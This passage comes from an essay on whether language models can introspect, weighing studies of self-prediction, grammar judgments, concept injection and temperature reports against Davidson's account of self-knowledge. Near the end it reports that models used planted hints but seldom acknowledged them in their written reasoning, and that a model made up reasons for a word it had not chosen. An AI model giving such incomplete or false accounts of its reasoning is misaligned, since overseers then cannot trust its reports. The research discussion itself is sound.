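Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by simulation, computing its answer internally and then reporting the second letter. This would explain the failures with long answers, which a model can't compute in full before it starts writing. Simulation also resembles the way a person decides whether she believes that leopards are dangerous pets, by thinking about leopards. GPT-4o can't predict Llama this way, because completing the sentence would reveal only GPT-4o's own answer.

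But an interpreter can easily give Llama the unfinished sentence and look at the second letter of what it writes, which the researchers' comparison excludes. Llama therefore has an advantage over another model that has studied its past answers, but not over an interpreter who is free to run it.

### Judging grammar

The advantage may also have a simpler explanation. Each model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself best by answering as it would anyway. In the same way, an identical twin can probably predict a woman's taste in music better than a stranger can, although the twin has no access to her mind. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) designed a test that accounts for this similarity in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

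They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". One can measure a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

If the model assigns the first sentence ten times as much probability as the second, its preference is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, using eight different wordings, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training.

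The researchers tested 21 openly available models, the largest with 405 billion weights. Their main analysis used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough for a difference to show. The correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation with a near twin's probabilities. In a second experiment, the models chose the better of two words to continue a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random strings of words, so that models could not agree merely because they had all learned the right answer. The models again showed no special access to their own probabilities.

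The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by both methods, so they understood the questions. Although the questions were about English and not about the model, a native speaker would answer them using the same knowledge of English that she uses when she talks. The models' answers apparently drew on somewhat different knowledge from what guides their writing, which is a reason not to treat what a model says about language as a report of how it uses language.

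These results conflict less with the earlier study than they seem to, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models also did badly before such training. Binder and colleagues did not control for similarity between models, though, so the twin test does weaken the case that their trained models had privileged access. Song, Mahowald and Hu acknowledge that larger or commercial models might pass their test.

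### Putting a concept into a model

In both studies, researchers compared what a model said with how it behaved. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead altered the internal activations of Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether the models could detect the change.

To find activations for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations after the same request about other words. He could then add the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

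Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. To pass, it had to report detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept correctly. This order rules out the possibility that it inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported detecting a thought. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answered with no, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result.

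Sometimes the model reported nothing unusual even though the concept affected its words. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Strong injections often made it talk about the concept without reporting anything unusual.

This makes a positive report far more informative than a denial. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 50 of 100 trials, and the model detects 10 of these injections and says it notices nothing in the other 90 trials. All 10 of its positive reports are correct, but 40 of its 90 denials are wrong. After a denial, the chance of an injection is still 44%, compared with 50% before asking. A listener therefore can't presume that such a model's reports are generally right, as people presume of each other.

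Lindsey also tested whether models can identify which words they meant to say. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote the reply "bread" on its behalf. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he had added the activations for "bread" before the reply, the model was more likely to say it had chosen the word, and it made up a reason. Adding them after the reply didn't have this effect. So the model's claim depended on something like an internal record of what it had been about to say, but the claim was still false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

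### What the model notices

Other researchers have found similar effects in models that anyone can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes replications by Vogel in a Qwen model and by Lederman and Mahowald in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually answered that no injection had occurred, even though the probabilities it gave to possible answers reflected the injection. The researchers altered the model only during the first turn of the conversation and had stopped by the time they asked about it. An interpreter who read only the model's written answers would have missed the evidence in the probabilities.

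It is less clear what these models detect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment a model was in an unusual state whenever someone had altered its activations, and never otherwise. A model that could detect only that its state was unusual would therefore do as well as one that could detect the alteration. Similarly, a driver may notice that her car is pulling to the left without being able to tell whether a flat tyre or the wind is causing it.

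To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the text of the conversation pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models frequently reported an injection in these trials, even after the researchers had explained the difference. The experiment did not include Claude Opus 4.1, which might have done better. Still, the results are good evidence that at least some models that appear to report an injection are responding to anything out of place. According to Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald similarly argue that models can tell that something is wrong but not which concept caused it.

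Noticing that something is wrong could still involve privileged access. Singh and colleagues accept that detecting an injection does involve it, because the text alone doesn't reveal the injection. But they argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent its own states as states. Their example is a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. Its reports might be very reliable, but it wouldn't be reflecting on itself. Even a model that told injections and odd texts apart perfectly might work like this, so they think researchers will also need to find out how a model produces its reports.

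### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan set a much lower standard. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. Their example is sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and judged from this plain sentence that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it wrote a strange sentence about stampeding hordes and judged that its temperature was high. In both cases, the temperature affected the report through the sentence. By the same standard, the account of reading the poem aloud doesn't count, since nothing suggests that the process it describes took place.

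In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that this standard is too low. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he has not introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any a third party could use with no more computation.

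In one experiment, four models each wrote factual, ordinary or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then judged their own temperature. They nearly always said it was high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence, and all of these judgements were no better than chance. This result counts strongly against treating temperature reports as self-knowledge, but it is weak evidence about other states, because the software applies the temperature setting after the network has calculated its probabilities. There was therefore little reason to expect the network to have privileged access to that setting.

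The definitions classify some typical reports differently.

| A model's report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a language model", repeated from training | No, because it doesn't depend on what is happening inside the model now | No, because anyone can know this | No, because it would say this whatever state it was in |
| "My temperature is low", inferred from a dull sentence | Yes, if this is correct | No, because another reader could infer it as easily | No, because it relied on its own output |
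| "I detect a thought about bread", before it has written about bread | Yes, if the injected thought caused the report | Yes, if nobody else could find this out as reliably and cheaply | Yes, if it registered internally that it had the thought |

Davidson wanted to explain why a speaker needs no evidence to say what she believes, although her listener does. A model that judges its temperature from a sentence it wrote relies on the same evidence as everyone else, so it is interpreting itself. Comșa and Shanahan would accept this description, because they model their definition on theories that people understand themselves much as they understand others. But their definition therefore leaves out the difference Davidson wanted to explain. Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition captures that difference better, since it requires the model to be in a better position than an outsider.

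Their standard doesn't match Davidson's view exactly. A model could meet it by drawing conclusions from evidence more efficiently than anyone else, whereas Davidson's speaker doesn't need to draw any, and people presume she is right without her having to outperform a rival. But their definition does fit his view that an interpreter misses nothing, because it allows an outsider to discover the same state by a method that takes more work, like the observer who measures a woman's arm with a protractor.

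Lindsey's requirement that a model register its own thought goes beyond this difference, as does a similar requirement from Singh and colleagues. Davidson rejected the idea that a speaker looks at her thoughts on an inner screen, so he would not have expected to find a part of the network that scans the rest. He did think that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false, which excludes the program with the threshold. Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, also objects to a lightweight account, on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. But Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may really introspect, and might even be better at it than people.

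### Reports that come from training

Developers can decide much of what a model says about itself. If they train it to say that it has no preferences, it will probably say so whether or not it has any. The report is then good evidence of what the developers wanted but very poor evidence of whether the model has preferences.

Training also affected Lindsey's results. Models trained only to predict text often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none, and did no better overall than chance. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part, and versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests performed better, but some of those versions also reported many thoughts that weren't there. So how often a model reports noticing something depends partly on how willing its training has made it to give such reports.

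Further training can also improve a model's reports. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections, with no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts not used in this training. The paper takes this as a sign that models have more ability to introspect than they normally show. Singh and colleagues warn that such training might instead give a model a new mechanism for one task. It would be hard to tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

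But a trained report can still be reliable. Parents teach a child to say "I'm hungry", and she then says it when she is hungry and not when she isn't. A model's report is reliable in the same way if the model, with the same training, would have reported something different had its state been different. Concept injection tests this directly by comparing the same trained model with and without an injected concept.

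Another approach is to change how a model behaves without teaching it to describe the change. After Binder and colleagues had taught GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, they trained it on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This also changed how it answered other questions. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating what it had learned to say about itself. This result does not answer the objection about similarity, because the altered model also resembled its present self more than its past self.

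In a study that Lindsey describes, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. However, a model might have learned from the many texts about gamblers that anyone who makes such choices would call himself a risk-taker. Song, Mahowald and Hu raise a similar doubt about a related experiment, in which models trained to write insecure code said their code was insecure.

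Plunkett and colleagues avoided the problem by training GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for various considerations. A model choosing between flats, for instance, might learn to count quietness three times as heavily as size. The models could not have learned their weights from existing text, but they reported them fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. This is some of the better evidence that a model's description of itself can depend on what it is actually like. Singh and colleagues note that the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training, in which case they were retrieving that fact rather than observing how they were deciding at the time.

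Researchers also have to make sure that a model can't get the right answer from the text alone. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about good and bad behaviour, with labels calculated from its own activations, and asked it to label more sentences. It did well, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations. But a model can recognise that telling a crying baby you hate her is bad behaviour, so it could guess that sentence's label without monitoring anything. When Singh and colleagues calculated labels from an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to good and bad behaviour, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

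A similar control undermined Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' study of conflicting beliefs. They gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and asked them to report how far their internal states favoured Paris or Rome. On one version of this task, Google's Gemma 3 chose the correct label out of three 48% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the names "France" and "Rome", and it chose correctly 57% of the time. The classifier therefore described Gemma's conflict more accurately than Gemma did, without access to Gemma's activations as it read the evidence.

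Researchers can also test a model's reports by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, describes experiments that did this by adding hints about the right answer to questions. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases. Such reasoning can look like a full account of how a model reached its answer but omit what decided it.

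Most of these experiments concern concepts, settings or habits rather than beliefs of the kind Davidson discussed. Lindsey suggests injecting whole propositions, but a model could then report the injected belief correctly without monitoring its own states. Suppose researchers changed a model's internal state so that it came to believe that Wagner died happy, and it then said "I believe that Wagner died happy". It could have reached this answer as a person would, by considering how Wagner died, and its report would still depend on the injected belief. A test that required self-monitoring would therefore hold a language model to a higher standard than people normally have to meet when they say what they believe.
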